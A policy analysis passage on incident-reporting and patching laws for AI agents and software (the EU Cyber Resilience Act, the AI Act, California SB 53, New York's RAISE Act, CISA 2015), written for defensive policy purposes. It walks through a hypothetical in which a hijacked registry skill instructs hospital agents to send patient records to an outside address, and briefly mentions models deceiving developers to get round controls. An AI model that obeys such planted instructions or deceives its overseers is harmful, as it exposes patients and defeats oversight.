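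Under the official text on EUR-Lex, an incident is severe if it could weaken a product's ability to protect sensitive data, or could lead to malicious code in a user's systems. The malicious invoice would probably qualify, even though it exploited no ordinary software bug. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and all users where appropriate, how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is slow, the response team may tell them instead. Response teams can delay passing on a report when sharing it more widely would be dangerous. Reporting does not by itself increase a company's liability.

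Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The act's main gap is in patching. Its full product rules, which include handling vulnerabilities, start in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Even then, the act will require manufacturers to supply fixes but won't require customers to install them.

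The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* describes. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* says that this duty formally began on 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Until then, the reporting duty seems to cover few systems.

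When those rules take effect, companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will mostly report to the European Commission's AI Office. The amended text on EUR-Lex lets the office order corrective measures and fine companies that ignore them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the office. They can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Its deadlines include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

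The US has no general equivalent, but three states have laws for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control or theft of model weights that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which physically injured nobody, would probably count only if it involved such deception.

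New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could notice a developer repeating a mistake, which a single incident report may not reveal.

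| Law | In effect | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Must others be told? | Must anyone fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Since September 2026 | Manufacturer to response team and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Affected users, sometimes all users | Manufacturer, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | In practice from December 2027 | Provider to national authority or AI Office | Usually 15 days | No | Provider must take corrective action |
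| AI Act, most capable models | Since August 2025 | Developer to AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | No | Developer must report possible measures |
| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Frontier developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, with 24-hour notice to an authority if lives are at risk | No | No specific fix |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large frontier developer to a state office | 72 hours | No | No specific fix |

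### A protection that keeps expiring

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, by contrast, does not require companies to report attacks, but it protects those that share information about them with each other or with the government. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists protections against lawsuits, competition law and public-records requests, and limits on how regulators can use the information. These protections cover the sharing, not the breach itself, so a hospital's patients could still sue over their stolen records.

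The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions, the current one ending on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech. A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend the law again, according to Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

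Short extensions weaken the law even while it is in force. A company's lawyers can approve a single report under the current protections, but they will hesitate to approve an automatic feed that might lose its protection within weeks. This would most affect the sharing of indicators of compromise, which are of little use unless companies share them automatically.

### One poisoned skill and three organisations

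Suppose a commercial developer sells hospitals in the EU an agent that processes referral letters. The agent and several rival products read scanned forms using a skill from a volunteer-run registry. An attacker takes over the skill publisher's account and adds an instruction to the skill to send patient records to an outside address. The developer's agent installs skill updates without asking anyone. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, one hospital discovers the leak and calls the developer.

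The developer has to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Installing unreviewed versions is arguably an actively exploited vulnerability. Even if it isn't, the loss of patient records makes the event a severe incident. The developer also has to tell the affected hospital, and would find it hard to justify not telling its other customers. The AI Act probably adds no requirements yet, because its high-risk rules have not taken effect.

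Data protection law requires the hospital itself to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, and to tell patients if the risk to them is high. If the hospital falls under the EU's NIS2 rules for important services, as many do, it must also warn the cyber authorities within 24 hours. It does not have to tell other hospitals. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require it to install the developer's update either, though a regulator might later punish it for leaving patient data exposed.

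Of the three organisations, only the registry can withdraw the skill for everyone, yet it may have no duty to report. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says the platform will accept reports from open-source software stewards, which support free software without selling it, only once their duties apply. It is also unclear whether a skill registry would count as a steward. The registry can report voluntarily, and under the act, doing so creates no extra obligations.

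A hospital that uses the same skill with a rival's agent could therefore get no warning. Its supplier doesn't know about the attack, and the first developer has to notify only its own users. The national response team could warn the public, but only if it realises that the skill works in other products. Because the legal duty to notify is tied to one product, while the attack can also reach other products that use the skill, the people most exposed to a repeat are among the least certain to be warned.

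In the US, the same leak would require even less reporting. SB 53 would not apply, because the leak injured nobody and involved no deceptive model, and the RAISE Act would not yet be in force. Federal health privacy rules would give the hospital up to 60 days to tell its patients.

### Pledges, insurance and contracts

Governments and companies can also promise to share warnings. The Paris Call of 9 November, reproduced in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The signatories agree that it is valuable to share timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, including between competing developers, but they promise only to explore whether a mechanism for this would help. The text sets no deadline for any report.

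The Dutch list has nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies. The US, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list. A French safety group said that the declaration has no means of enforcement, which is a fair criticism. In the two-firm example, a promise from the supplier helps only if the manufacturer believes it, and the Paris Call gives the manufacturer no way to check. The declaration could still be useful if the signatories agree on what counts as an incident, since later laws could build on that definition.

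Insurance gives firms a financial reason to act. An insurer that covered both the manufacturer and the supplier would expect to pay out $1.04 million a year if neither had protection, so it could afford to offer both a discount for buying protection. An insurer that covered only one of them would have less reason to care about attacks spreading to the other. Insurers also see claims from many victims and might notice a repeat attack before any single company does. But most policies renew once a year, which is far too slow to respond to a new attack. An attack on a widely used model could also hit all of an insurer's clients at once, so insurers may exclude those losses from their policies.

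Contracts can require what the laws above leave out. A hospital could require its agent's developer to warn it within 24 hours, supply a test for each serious attack and deliver a fix within a week. The hospital could also agree to install urgent fixes promptly, which would protect the developer's other customers. Contractors can lose work over security failures. Nextgov reported in October 2026 that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed patch led to a breach. But a small clinic has little power to negotiate, and a private warning clause doesn't help organisations outside the contract.

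### Should reporting and patching be compulsory?

The argument for mandatory reporting is that a victim that keeps quiet saves money and avoids embarrassment, while the next victim bears the loss. Voluntary schemes attract companies that were already willing to share, and research on hidden attacks suggests that the worst incidents are the least likely to become known. A law can also help firms that want to protect themselves, because each can then expect its partners to do the same.

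Some evidence suggests that forced openness works. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that US state laws requiring companies to notify people of breaches cut identity theft from those breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, but these laws mainly help people protect themselves after their data is stolen, whereas a report that leads to a fix could prevent later thefts.

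Opponents can point out that a 24-hour deadline takes people away from containing the attack. Because the deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, it also gives a careless company a reason not to look for one. Agencies may receive thousands of minor reports and miss the important one. A central collection of records of unfixed flaws is an attractive target, and criminals already appear to have searched bug-bounty submissions. A law that made everyone install an update within a day would also prevent the staged rollout that might catch a mistake like CrowdStrike's.

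These objections are much stronger against compulsory installation than against compulsory reporting. A first report can be a few lines long, and the Cyber Resilience Act already allows response teams to hold back dangerous details. Whether to install a fix depends on what each agent does and how much harm an interruption would cause, which a hospital can judge better than a legislature. It would make sense to compel reports and fixes from suppliers that can protect many users at once, and to leave the timing of installation to operators, who should pay for the harm to others if they wait too long. The duty to warn should also cover registries, so that a warning can reach everyone who installed the same malicious skill.
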